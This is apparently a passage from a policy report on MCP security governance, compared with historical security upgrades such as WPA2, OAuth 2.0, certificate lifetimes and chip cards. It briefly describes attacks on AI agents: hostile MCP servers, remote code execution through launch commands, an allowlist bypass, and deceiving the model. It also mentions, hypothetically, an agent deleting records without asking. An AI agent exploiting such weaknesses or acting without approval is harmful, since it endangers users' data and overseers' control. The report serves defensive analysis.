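- **Browser warnings.** In 2017, Google's Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure". It extended the label to all unencrypted pages in 2018. Sites that did nothing now looked unsafe to their own visitors.
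- **A federal mandate.** The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Because the changes came within about three years of each other, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The mandate covered only a small part of the web, so its direct effect was probably modest. Unlike GOSIP, it required agencies to use something compatible with what everyone else was using. Browsers already supported HTTPS, so each agency could protect its visitors without waiting for anyone else. Free tools and a mandate may achieve less for a control such as DNSSEC, which also needs a second group to act.

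Bucknall and colleagues suggest equivalents for agents. Developers could build free tools that scan and certify MCP servers, the official kits could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, and large companies or government agencies could demand certification. But these measures can only promote a control that exists, and MCP still has no way to verify who wrote a tool.

They also advise treating the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. Their evidence does not fully support this, because their four examples are all slow upgrades and leave out easier ones such as SSH. They do not show that MCP already has a large security deficit, and they recognise an advantage that the internet lacked. Some attacks on agents work by deceiving the AI model, and a developer can update the model to resist them without changing the protocol. These updates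 make the remaining risk easier to reduce but also harder to predict, because they can introduce new weaknesses.

### A new way to register clients, with the old one as a fallback

MCP has already replaced one security mechanism that worked badly. Under OAuth, a developer normally registers a client with each authorization server in advance. This works for a website that lets people sign in with Google, because its developer knows which authorization server it will use, but an MCP client may need to connect to a server its developer has never heard of.

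The March 2025 revision therefore relied on dynamic client registration (DCR), in which the client registers itself when it connects. It sends the authorization server details such as a name and a return address, and receives an ID. This put a heavy burden on server developers, many of whom, according to Bucknall and colleagues, lacked the expertise to implement DCR correctly. The authorization server also has to rely on what the client reports about its own identity. In the server measurements described earlier, nearly every tested server let a new client register any return address, which an attacker could use to steal sign-in codes.

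In November 2025, MCP moved to Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD). The client's developer publishes a document on the web that lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. The client uses the document's web address as its ID, and the authorization server fetches the document to check the details. An attacker can still publish such a document, but only on a domain the attacker controls, which an administrator can block and a consent page can show to the user.

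MCP kept DCR as a fallback for authorization servers that do not support CIMD. This lets clients keep connecting to those servers, but it also preserves the weakness, because an attacker can register through DCR even if every honest client uses CIMD. A payroll service that adds CIMD therefore gains little protection from this attack until it also turns off open registration, which would cut off any customer whose assistant still needs it. Client developers also have a reason to support DCR for as long as some services offer nothing else.

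The July 2026 revision formally deprecated DCR, meaning that developers should not adopt it in new software. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows DCR's removal in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, at least 28 months after DCR entered the protocol and at least 20 months after its replacement did.

The same revision also made DCR easier to use. Clients must now declare what kind of application they are, so that authorization servers stop rejecting sign-ins from desktop programs. Model Context Protocol describes this as a hardening measure required for OAuth compliance, but it removes an annoyance that might have pushed developers towards CIMD.

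If the maintainers remove DCR in 2027, they will have moved far faster than the operators who took two decades to encrypt the web. Removing it from the specification will not by itself turn off the registration pages on existing servers.

### Is launching a local command a design flaw?

In the other case, the two sides disagreed over whether anything needed repair. OX Security reported in April 2026 that MCP's official kits run whatever launch command a client's configuration contains. The command is meant to start a local server, which then exchanges messages with the client through standard input and output ("stdio").

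OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls the behaviour an architectural design decision that every product built on the kits inherits. The firm's researchers ran commands on six companies' live services and placed a test package in nine of 11 MCP directories. They proposed a change to the official kits that would have protected many products at once. Without it, each developer has to find and deal with the problem separately, and the researchers argued in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* that "developers are not security engineers".

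OX Security's list of ten vulnerabilities in individual products offers some support for this view. Developers had patched only three of them when the firm published the list. The firm's headline figures are less informative, since 150 million downloads of the kits do not mean 150 million vulnerable systems.

Anthropic called the behaviour expected. In a reply quoted by ITPro, the company said there was no valid vulnerability because the user has to permit the change to the configuration file. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says more generally that the kits do not try to protect the client and server from each other, because a malicious local server can run code once somebody starts it. A company that wants isolation has to provide its own sandbox. The policy still counts authorization bypasses, sandbox escapes and similar flaws in the kits as vulnerabilities.

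Other developer tools work much the same way. The security company ARMO points to Jupyter, a widely used data analysis program that has started processes from commands in configuration files since about 2015. ARMO also argues that MCP requires more approval than some features of popular code editors. Cantina, another security firm, says MCP requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command and get the user's explicit approval.

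The two sides had different situations in mind. On a personal computer, the owner normally controls the configuration, so a program that runs the owner's commands is working as intended. A hosted service may let customers enter the launch command for a machine that belongs to someone else, as OX Security found in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool. Requiring the user's permission doesn't protect that machine, because the user may be the attacker. OX Security also reported an attack on the code editor Windsurf that required no user action. Anthropic's answer fits the first situation much better than the GPT Researcher and Windsurf cases, although the host's developer could have prevented the attack in both.

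One proposed fix was manifest-only execution. A server's developer would publish a manifest, a structured description of how to start the server, and clients would launch only verified servers. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, this would have broken the launch path of every existing stdio server. Server developers would have had to publish manifests and client developers would have had to enforce them, and coordinating this takes more work with every new server.

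OX Security also suggested restricting launches to an allowlist of approved commands, which would probably have broken fewer servers but also protected less. The firm's researchers bypassed one product's allowlist by using an approved program to run something else. Neither fix would stop a server that contains malicious code and starts in the approved way, as the backdoored Postmark server could have done.

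A less disruptive option would be for the kits to reject unfamiliar commands by default but let developers switch off the check. Some products would still break when they updated, but their developers could restore the old behaviour with a small change. Developers who had never considered the risk would have to decide whether to accept it.

*Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the kits remained under Anthropic's control after MCP moved to the AAIF. The company kept the launch behaviour. The matter may still be open, since the scope notes of MCP's Security Interest Group list the isolation of stdio processes as a subject for the transports working group (Model Context Protocol).

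This is weaker evidence of lock-in than the DCR case, because Anthropic's stated objection, that the design was sound, would have applied even if MCP had no users. But if the maintainers later change their minds, they will have far more servers to fix than they would have had in April 2026.

### Why MCP may be easier to repair than the internet

MCP's maintainers have shown that they can make changes that break existing software. The July 2026 revision removed the opening exchange between client and server, and the sessions that tied later messages to it, without first deprecating either. Developers who relied on sessions had to rewrite part of their software. In March 2025, the maintainers had added a feature that let programs send several messages in one batch, and they removed it that June.

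The official kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# all supported the July revision on the day of its release. At the time, MCP's top-tier kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. DNSSEC and IPv6 had no comparable set of kits and depended on thousands of separate network operators.

On 1 January 1983, the operators of ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, permanently disabled its original protocol, leaving only TCP/IP. Farrell and Saloner's inertia arises when a transition must be gradual, and a single switching date avoids that problem. But ARPANET was small and had one government funder, whereas no single organization can turn off all the old MCP servers. MCP's maintainers can only persuade the makers of a few kits and large host applications to move together, and the July release suggests that they are good at it.

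Developers had asked for the July changes, which matters when judging whether a safety repair would go as smoothly. Removing sessions lets any copy of a server answer any request, which makes a large service cheaper and more reliable to run. The developers who did the work of migrating got the benefit themselves, as companies did when they installed SSH. The release is therefore strong evidence that MCP's maintainers can coordinate a difficult change, but much weaker evidence that developers would accept one that mainly protects other people.

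A new kit doesn't replace an old server either. The July rules specify how clients should interpret replies from servers on earlier versions, so some old servers will keep working with new clients. This spares users a sudden loss of service, but it also puts the owners of those servers under much less pressure to update.

Advance notice can restore some of that pressure. In May, the Model Context Protocol project warned that clients will be expected, in a future version, to reject replies without the issuer value, which is a check against mix-up attacks. An operator who believes the warning has a reason to act before the rule arrives, much as Farrell and Saloner's buyers wait for a product they expect. But without a date, an operator can also reasonably put the work off.

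### What the twelve-month rule permits and what it delays

The Agentic AI Foundation noted that until 2026, MCP had no formal process for removing a feature, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. Old features could also linger. The transport that MCP used for its first remote servers, for example, had been deprecated since March 2025 with no removal date. At a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, large implementers called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt", according to the proposal for a new policy (Model Context Protocol).

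Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* now sets out the steps:

1. Any contributor can propose deprecating a feature, for example because it has a security risk that developers cannot mitigate in place. The proposal must describe how to migrate or state that no migration is needed.
2. If the core maintainers approve, the feature becomes deprecated when the next revision comes out. It must stay in the protocol for at least twelve months after that.
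3. The core maintainers can then remove it from a later revision.

The policy helps repair because once a deprecation is final, removing the feature needs no second proposal, so opponents do not automatically get another full debate. Top-tier kits must mark the feature as deprecated in their code and should display a warning when a program uses it. The warning is MCP's closest equivalent to Chrome's "not secure" label, but it is aimed at developers, who may already know about the problem, rather than the people whose data is at risk.

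Twelve months is only the minimum. The period starts when a revision is released, not when the maintainers make their decision, and a feature can be removed only in a revision published after the period ends. A revision published on 27 July 2027 would have to keep DCR, which could then remain until the next one. The maintainers can also leave a deprecated feature in place for much longer. The registry published with the July 2026 revision listed no features removed under the policy. Under the old informal arrangements, message batching was removed within three months.

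According to the proposal, the period is long enough for two of the six-month release cycles that maintainers had discussed, one for the kits to support migration and one for everyone else to migrate. Developers would have less reason to build on MCP if any feature could disappear in the next release. A year seems sensible for a feature that is outdated but harmless, but when a feature is unsafe, attackers also have another year to exploit it.

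In an emergency, the core maintainers can shorten the period to as little as 90 days. The feature must have a vulnerability that has a published advisory or that attackers are known to be exploiting, and no in-place mitigation can exist. The last condition is hard to meet. Authorization servers can make DCR less dangerous by restricting return addresses and showing better consent pages, and a host can check a launch command before running it. Neither feature would clearly qualify, even if many developers never took these precautions. The exception is therefore more useful for flaws that nobody can work around than for flaws that developers could avoid but some don't.

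The policy's waiting period applies only when the maintainers retire part of MCP, so they can still add a new MUST in the next revision, as they did with the issuer check. Removing an unsafe option that people already rely on is usually harder than adding a safer one, and DCR shows how long the two can coexist.

Removing a feature from the specification also doesn't oblige a kit to drop it. The proposal left open how long top-tier kits should support old revisions. If they support only the newest revision, a developer who rarely updates could go straight from a version that predates the warning to one without the feature. The proposal suggested supporting every revision from at least the past twelve months, which would let developers see the warning but would also keep deprecated features in use for longer.

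Companies may have no timetable for removing old tools. *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It* (Nwodo, 2026) describes teams that install a new version of a tool but leave the old one running because removing it feels risky. The employee who added it changes jobs, and agents keep calling a tool that no longer has an owner. Nwodo draws on professional experience and gives no measurements, but the account is plausible because switching off an old tool may cause an immediate outage, while leaving it on usually causes no visible trouble. Nwodo recommends that companies give every tool a named owner, a version number and, when they replace it, a published removal date.

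## When have earlier industry bodies produced strong or weak security?

A published deadline for removing weak security has little effect if companies can ignore it without consequences. The makers of Wi-Fi equipment, sign-in software, website certificates and payment cards have tried to replace widely used but weak security, with very different results. Four questions help compare these efforts. Did the companies that set the rules suffer when security failed? Who could block a stronger rule? Could outsiders see whether a product complied? And could a dominant company or group enforce the rule by refusing to connect to products that broke it?

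### How Wi-Fi encryption went from broken to compulsory

Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme was called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) because its designers wanted a radio link to be as private as a cable. It was an optional part of the wireless standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineers' association that writes standards, published in 1997.

WEP uses a secret key and a 24-bit number that changes from packet to packet to generate a stream of random-looking bits, which it mixes with the message. Two packets with the same number get the same stream, and an eavesdropper who combines them can cancel the stream out, leaving a blend of the two messages that is often easy to untangle. The 24-bit number has only about 16.8 million possible values. At early Wi-Fi's top speed of 11 megabits per second, a busy access point that counted through them in order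 would run out in about five hours. If it picked them at random, the first repeat would probably come within 5,000 packets, or a few seconds.

Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner published this attack and several others in 2001. The same year, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how to recover the key itself, and free programs soon did it automatically.

WEP's keys were only 40 bits long because of US export rules in the 1990s, but longer keys would not have stopped its keystreams from repeating. Borisov and colleagues attribute the flaws partly to a lack of review by outside cryptographers. WEP is therefore poor evidence for the weakest-common-denominator theory, since a committee whose members all wanted strong encryption could have made the same mistakes.

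The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association of equipment makers, began certifying products in March 2000, and its early tests included WEP. A product could therefore pass a test for a control that barely protected anyone. The five-step scale has the same limitation, since a control can be rated "required and tested" and still not work.

eWEEK's *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security* lists the stages in which the Alliance replaced WEP. In 2003 it added tests for Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), a stopgap that most existing equipment could run after a software update. In September 2004 it began optional certification for WPA2, which uses much stronger encryption. In March 2006 it made WPA2 compulsory for every new product carrying the Wi-Fi label.

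The IEEE wrote 802.11i, the standard underlying WPA2, and the Wi-Fi Alliance turned it into a certification test. According to the Alliance's *Q&A WPA2™*, a certified product has to implement the standard's mandatory elements. The certification sticker also made compliance easy to see. John Greiner, chief technology officer at Legal Services for New York City, told eWEEK that he used it to screen out products quickly.

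Equipment makers had commercial reasons to accept the rule. The Wi-Fi Alliance said when it introduced WPA2 that many large customers wanted the full IEEE standard, and that some needed its encryption to meet regulations. The new products also worked with WPA equipment, so customers could upgrade gradually. This is Spulber's favourable case, in which buyers understand a risk and sellers gain by reducing it.

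Nearly 600 products had earned WPA2 certification by the time it became compulsory, according to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *WPA2™ Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ Products* (2006). The 18 months when certification was optional had shown that the technology worked and that companies could afford it. But because many manufacturers were already adopting WPA2, it is harder to credit the requirement with its spread. The requirement probably helped mainly by bringing in the rest, including makers of cheap home equipment whose buyers rarely asked about encryption.

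The Wi-Fi Alliance's label showed which security features new products supported, but not whether their owners had switched them on. In 2005, thieves broke into the network of the US retailer TJX through a shop's Wi-Fi that still used WEP, and went on to steal at least 45.7 million card numbers. The card industry later banned WEP from shops' payment systems, with a final deadline of June 2010, seven years after the Alliance had begun testing a replacement.

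### OAuth 2.0 and the cost of leaving choices open

Under OAuth 1.0, a client signed every request with a secret key, so someone who copied a request could not alter it or forge new ones. Many developers found the signatures hard to get right. OAuth 2.0 replaced them with bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. The tokens stay secret only if the connection is properly encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind HTTPS.

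In July 2012, shortly before the IETF published OAuth 2.0, its lead author Eran Hammer announced that he had resigned and taken his name off the standard. Hammer (2012) described "death by a thousand cuts" over three years and more than two dozen drafts. Carvalho (2012), in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, forwarded an excerpt in which Hammer objected to the loss of signatures and the reliance on TLS alone.

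Hammer's broader complaint was that the group settled disputes by leaving the choice open. Developers of consumer websites wanted something small and fixed, while sellers of corporate identity systems wanted something they could adapt to each customer. In his account, the group ended up with more of a framework for building a protocol than a protocol itself.

The finished standard partly supports this. It warns that it is likely to produce "a wide range of non-interoperable implementations" because it has so many optional components. The V.42 modem standard was a similar compromise.

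Others in the IETF disagreed with Hammer's account. One participant in *Oauth blog post* (2012), a thread on the IETF's discussion list, wrote that Hammer had stepped down because the group did not agree with certain design decisions. Losing that argument would not show that the committee was captured. Another message in the thread addressed the charge that corporate vendors dominated. Its sender saw no easy way to involve everyone who uses a protocol as common as OAuth or TLS, and thought most developers should simply use a library written by experts.

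This division of labour is sensible if the libraries are good and the standard leaves their users few dangerous choices. A reader who commented on Bray (2012), in *Oauth2 dead*, doubted that the standard did this. The reader wrote that developers want a server they can get right without studying ten pages of security advice, and that a protocol that suits Google might be bad for start-ups. The reader had used OAuth 1.0 extensively but admitted having no experience with OAuth 2.0.

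Attacks followed, although not all of them were OAuth's fault. Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook* describes how the researcher Egor Homakov obtained sign-in credentials for any application that a Facebook user had previously authorized. The attack also relied on a bug in Chrome. Homakov reported the problem to Facebook's security team because "they are the biggest provider and their decisions matter". A provider of that size can change the rules for every application that uses its sign-in, but not for sign-in through other providers.

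The IETF closed many of the options, but it took more than 12 years. The main step was RFC 9700, security guidance published in January 2025.

| Choice | The standard of 2012 | The guidance of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PKCE, the defence against stolen sign-in codes | Did not yet exist | MUST for apps that cannot keep a secret, recommended for others |
| Checking the client's return address | A client may register only part of the address | The whole address MUST match, with an exception for port numbers on the user's own machine |
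| Sending the token back through the browser's address bar | Allowed | SHOULD NOT |
| Giving the user's password to the client | Allowed | MUST NOT |
| Tying a token to one client, so that a thief cannot use it | No mechanism | SHOULD |

OAuth 2.1, a rewrite that the working group took up in 2020, drops the two disfavoured sign-in methods and requires PKCE from nearly all clients that use the remaining one.

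The last row of the table comes closest to addressing Hammer's complaint about signatures, but it is still only a recommendation. On the other points, the IETF eventually moved towards fewer choices, which supports Hammer's judgement that the original standard had too many. But this doesn't show that a stricter standard would have done better in 2012. OAuth 2.0 spread to phones, televisions and corporate servers partly because it was flexible, and PKCE protects against an attack that became serious only with mobile apps.

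No label or shared test shows whether a website's sign-in follows the guidance, so visitors can't tell. This matters because the general study of OAuth mentioned earlier found gaps at nearly every sign-in provider it examined. MCP could require PKCE from the start because it had no older sign-in clients to keep working, but many of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested did not fully enforce it.

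### Website certificates and the power to refuse

A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, check who controls a site's domain name and sign a certificate that is valid for a fixed period. The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which issuers and browser makers vote separately. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers', so a little over a third of the issuers can block it.

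Long-lived certificates are risky because a domain can change hands while the old owner's certificate still works. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone could buy a domain, obtain a 13-month certificate and return the domain for a full refund. They could then impersonate the domain's next owner for most of a year. Browsers can reject a certificate before it expires, but the methods are unreliable, and several major browsers don't check whether most certificates have been revoked.

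Long certificate lifetimes also slow repairs. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) reports that phasing out certificates based on MD5, a broken signing method, took five years because some were valid for that long. Phasing out SHA-1, MD5's successor, took three years.

The Forum's limit had already fallen from 60 months to 39 when Google proposed 398 days in February 2017. The table shows the votes, excluding abstentions.

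| Date | Proposed maximum | Issuers for and against | Browser makers for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1–24 | 2–2 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days | At least two-thirds for | All for | Passed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, along with other browser rules | 15–4 | 5–0 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days, in steps until 2029 | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

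Let's Encrypt, the free nonprofit service, was the only issuer to support the first proposal, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). Three weeks later the members accepted a limit of 825 days, or about 27 months. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) presented this limit as the consensus that the failed vote had revealed. The members rejected a large change and then accepted a small one, as the five-firm example predicts when an existing rule stays in force if talks fail.

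Issuers' objections were mainly about their customers. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, said the issuer Entrust Datacard was voting against the second attempt to shorten certificate lifetimes because the proposal's supporters had not provided a comprehensive security analysis and website owners disliked the idea. In a poll by the issuer DigiCert, 81% of the customers who responded opposed the change, and 70% used no automation to replace certificates. For customers without automation, a shorter lifetime meant more manual work and a greater risk that a forgotten renewal would take their site down.

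The complaint about a lack of evidence was reasonable in 2019, but Ma and colleagues later supplied some. They found more than 9 million certificates from 2016 to 2023 that would have let a third party impersonate a site, affecting 4.5 million domains. In their abstract, they estimate that a 90-day limit would reduce this access by 75%. In their introduction, they give lower ranges, from 42% to 70% fewer of these certificates, and call even that reduction "optimistic". They could not measure how often anyone had exploited such a certificate, although known malicious actors controlled some of them.

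By September 2019, all seven voting browser makers supported limiting certificate lifetimes to 398 days, including Microsoft and Qihoo 360, both of which had voted against the limit in 2017. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) still failed because only 35% of the certificate issuers' votes were in favour.

Apple then acted without the Forum. Every browser or operating system relies on a list of issuers whose certificates it accepts, and the list's maker decides who is on it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record Apple announcing that it would enforce a 398-day limit on the lifetime of certificates issued from 1 September. Google's representative expressed support at the same meeting. Helme's *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020* puts Safari's share of the browser market at only about 18%,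 but few websites are willing to turn away that many visitors.

Apple could penalize an issuer as well as reject its longer-lasting certificates. Dean Coclin of DigiCert had first assumed that an issuer could keep selling these certificates for use outside Apple's products. After other members corrected him, Coclin (2020) explained in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* that Apple would treat this as a breach of policy and might stop trusting the issuer altogether. The issuer could then lose all its business with public websites, even if no Apple user had ever encountered the certificate involved.

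Google adopted the same limit for Chrome. Mozilla surveyed the issuers on its list and found that all intended to comply by September. It also said it planned to pursue the change through its own policy process if the Forum's next vote failed.

In July 2020 the Forum voted on a package that wrote the browser makers' separate rules into the shared standard. Seven of the 20 issuers that had opposed a 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes ten months earlier voted for the package, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy. Four voted against it, one abstained and eight did not vote, as a comparison with the list in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) shows. Issuers could support the package and still oppose shorter lifetimes, because rejecting it would no longer have kept the 825-day limit in practice and would have left them with several sets of browser rules to follow instead of one.

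The package contained many changes, so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote for shorter certificate lifetimes. In *VOTING BEGINS* (2020), the Greek issuer HARICA voted yes but called the 398-day limit controversial and restated its commitment to decisions by industry consensus.

### Why nobody voted against 47 days

Apple's 2025 proposal, endorsed by Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo, went much further than the ones issuers had defeated. It cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 200 days in March 2026, with further cuts to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. At least ten of the 24 issuers that had rejected 398 days in 2017, including Sectigo (called Comodo at the time), voted for 47. No issuer voted against the proposal and five abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

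One likely reason is that issuers feared another unilateral rule. Apple had already overridden a failed vote, so issuers could expect to get a better timetable by negotiating. But more websites had also begun renewing their certificates automatically, and issuers could sell tools for doing so. The proposal also gave companies nearly four years to reach the final limit, whereas the one from February 2017 would have taken full effect in six months. The votes alone can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

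Issuers have since kept ahead of the schedule. DigiCert moved to 199-day certificates in February 2026, three weeks before it had to, and will move to 99-day certificates in March 2027. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announced a default of 64 days from February 2027 and 45 days in 2028. Enforcement is easy because every certificate contains its start and end dates, which a browser can check. But the check can be evaded. According to the 2019 proposal, issuers had repeatedly backdated certificates to get round new rules.

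The limit on certificate lifetimes is strict and well enforced, but the underlying problem remains. According to the Internet Society, certificates that outsiders could misuse have multiplied since 2017 despite the shorter lifetimes. The total number of certificates has also grown enormously, so the problem might well have been worse under the old limits.

### Payment cards: an audit and a bill

The card networks have tried to make other companies improve their security by setting a long list of requirements with inspections and by changing who pays for fraud.

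Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB published the first Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004, and in 2006 they founded a council to maintain it. Among other things, the standard requires any business that handles card numbers to encrypt them when sending them over public networks, restrict who can see them and keep logs. The card networks enforce these rules through the banks that process shops' payments, which can fine a shop or, in extreme cases, stop processing its payments. Large merchants undergo a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

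Compliance has been uneven. Among the organisations that the telecommunications company Verizon assessed, the share that was fully compliant between annual assessments rose from 11% in 2012 to 55% in 2016, then fell to 28% in 2019. An assessment also describes only the period it covers. The US retailer Target passed one in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its tills.

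The second method concerned counterfeit cards. A magnetic stripe contains the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip uses a secret key that never leaves the card to produce a different code for each payment, so a copied code is useless for the next purchase. Europay, Mastercard and Visa developed the shared chip standard in the 1990s, but shops had little reason to buy new terminals because the bank that issued the card normally paid for counterfeit fraud.

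The card networks changed this by shifting liability for counterfeit cards to whichever side of a transaction had not adopted chips, though neither side was required to adopt them. The shift took effect in Britain in January 2005 and in the United States in October 2015. If a thief copies the magnetic stripe of a chip card and uses the duplicate in a shop whose terminal cannot read chips, the loss now falls on the shop's bank, which usually passes it on to the shop. If the terminal can read chips but the copied card never had one, the bank that issued the card pays.

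Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud at US merchants with chip terminals was 87% lower than in September 2015. The number of US merchant locations that accepted chips had risen from about 392,000 to 3.7 million. Chip acceptance never reached "required" on the five-step scale, but it spread much faster than many requirements do.

The 87% figure comes from a company that promoted the change, and it leaves out fraud that moved elsewhere. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud in the United States fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing too, so not all of that increase came from thieves changing their methods.

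Britain had a similar experience with chip cards. Between 2004 and 2008, losses from lost and stolen cards roughly halved, from £114 million to £54 million, but fraud by phone, post and internet more than doubled, from £151 million to £328 million. Total losses rose from £505 million to £610 million. The chip worked where both the card and the terminal used it, but cards kept the old magnetic stripe as a fallback. Thieves could still use copies of that stripe in countries without chip terminals, so counterfeit fraud rose too. Open registration remains available to attackers in MCP in much the same way.

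### What went with the strong outcomes

The table sets the main decisions against the four questions. Some entries are judgements that another reader might make differently.

| Decision | Did the rule-makers bear the harm? | Who could block a stronger rule? | Could outsiders see compliance? | Could a dominant party refuse to connect? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEP, 1997 | Very little | IEEE voters, though none is known to have tried | Yes, once the label existed | No | Broken |
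| Compulsory WPA2, 2006 | Partly, through lost sales | Members of the Wi-Fi Alliance | Yes, from the label | No, but the Alliance could withhold the label | Strong for new products |
| OAuth 2.0, 2012 | Some of them | Any determined group | Rarely | Only for its own sign-in | Weak |
| 398-day vote, 2017 | Very little | Just over a third of issuers, or half the browser makers | Yes, in every certificate | Yes, but none did | Weak |
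| 398-day browser rule, 2020 | Very little | Only the browser makers themselves | Yes, in every certificate | Yes, and Apple did | Strong |
| PCI DSS, 2004 | Partly, through the banks | The card networks | Only by inspection | Yes, but rarely | Mixed |
| Chip liability shift, 2015 | Partly, through the banks | The card networks | Yes, in every payment | Yes, but they charged for fraud instead | Strong against counterfeits |

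In all three strong outcomes, compliance was visible and somebody could penalize its absence. Apple could reject a certificate, a buyer could pass over a router without the label, and a bank could bill a shop for fraud on a copied card. OAuth and PCI DSS, where checking requires a specialist, did worse. WEP shows that when the design itself is bad, a visible test only helps it spread.

The power to block a change mattered most when it belonged to the companies that would have to do the work. Certificate issuers used that power for as long as it protected the old limit. Shops never had a vote on the liability shift. Wi-Fi manufacturers did accept a binding requirement, but nearly 600 products already met it and customers were asking for it.

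Whether the rule-makers themselves suffered from poor security is a less reliable guide to how strong their rules were. Browser makers do not compensate people who reach an impostor's site, yet they pushed for stricter rules for years, perhaps because they compete for users who expect protection. The card networks achieved their clearest success by changing who bore the loss, which supports Anderson and Moore's point about incentives.

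Four cases cannot establish a rule, especially when the cases are famous and their results were known before anyone scored them. SSH, for instance, spread without a label, a liability rule or a dominant company.

The February 2017 certificate vote is the clearest exception to this pattern. Compliance was as visible as it would be in 2020, and browser makers had the same power to reject certificates. During the vote, Alden (2017), writing for Comodo in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, asked whether Google would impose a 398-day limit in Chrome whatever the result. Google did not, and the limit stayed at more than twice that for three years.

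If only one browser blocks a site, its users may switch to another. In 2017 Google and Mozilla were in favour, Microsoft and Qihoo 360 were against, and Apple abstained. By the time Apple acted, all the large browser makers had publicly voted for the same limit, so it could expect them to follow. The browser makers' agreement with each other therefore probably explains the difference between the two years, and none of the four questions covers it.

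The makers of the main AI assistants are in much the same position as the browser makers. If ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all refused servers that lacked a certain protection, few toolmakers could ignore the requirement. This could work for the issuer value that guards against mix-up attacks, because a client can see whether a server sends it. Human approval would need another approach, since the assistants' makers would be the ones being checked. The Wi-Fi and card cases are closer models for that. An independent laboratory could test assistants for a label that buyers look for, or contracts could make an assistant's maker pay when its agent deletes records without asking.

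## Do competing standards bodies raise or lower the level of safety?

Before a laboratory can test assistants for a label, an organisation has to decide what the label requires. Several organisations would be willing to set the requirements, and the company behind a design (its sponsor) can often choose among them, which economists call forum shopping. A sponsor with a weak design might choose the least demanding body. But an endorsement from a body that approves everything persuades nobody, so the sponsor also has a reason to choose a strict one.

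### Why a sponsor might want a strict judge

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models this trade-off as a three-stage game. A design's sponsor first picks a standards body. The body then examines the design, may demand changes, and either endorses it or refuses. Users then decide whether to adopt the design, knowing how much weight the body gives their interests relative to the sponsor's.

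*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) presents a simple model in which a design is worth U = a + b + c to its users. Here a is the appeal everyone can see, b is quality that only the standards body can discover, and c is the value of any concession by the sponsor, such as a free patent licence. The body endorses the design if U + απ is at least zero, where π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the body gives it. A body with a high α will endorse some designs that are bad for users. Users can't observe b, but they can work out its average among the designs that such a body would endorse, and they adopt an endorsed design if U is at least zero at that average.

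Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5. The sponsor earns 4 if users adopt the design, minus 1 for each point it concedes. The table shows the lowest hidden quality that a body can endorse without losing users' trust.

| Visible appeal (a) | Concession (c) | Lowest quality endorsed | Chance of endorsement | Sponsor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
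| 1 | 0 | Any | 100% | 4.00 |
| −1 | 0 | −3 | 80% | 3.20 |
| −1 | 1 | Any | 100% | 3.00 |
| −4 | 0 | 3 | 20% | 0.80 |
| −4 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 1.25 |

The sponsor of the most appealing design can use a body that approves everything. If a design's appeal is −1, its sponsor does better to risk rejection than to make a concession that guarantees approval. If the appeal is −4 and the sponsor concedes nothing, users will trust only a body that rejects four designs in five. Such a body gives the sponsor's profit a quarter of the weight it gives users' interests. The sponsor does better to concede 1.5 points, which lets it use a body that weighs the two equally.

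If each further concession hurts a sponsor more than the last, the sponsor of a weak design will make more concessions and choose a stricter standards body. The sponsor of an attractive design can choose a friendly body and concede little, so the choice of a friendly body is not in itself evidence of a bad standard. MCP fits this pattern. Most of the large AI companies already used it when Anthropic helped found the AAIF, where Anthropic has a permanent seat on the top governing body and a temporary veto.

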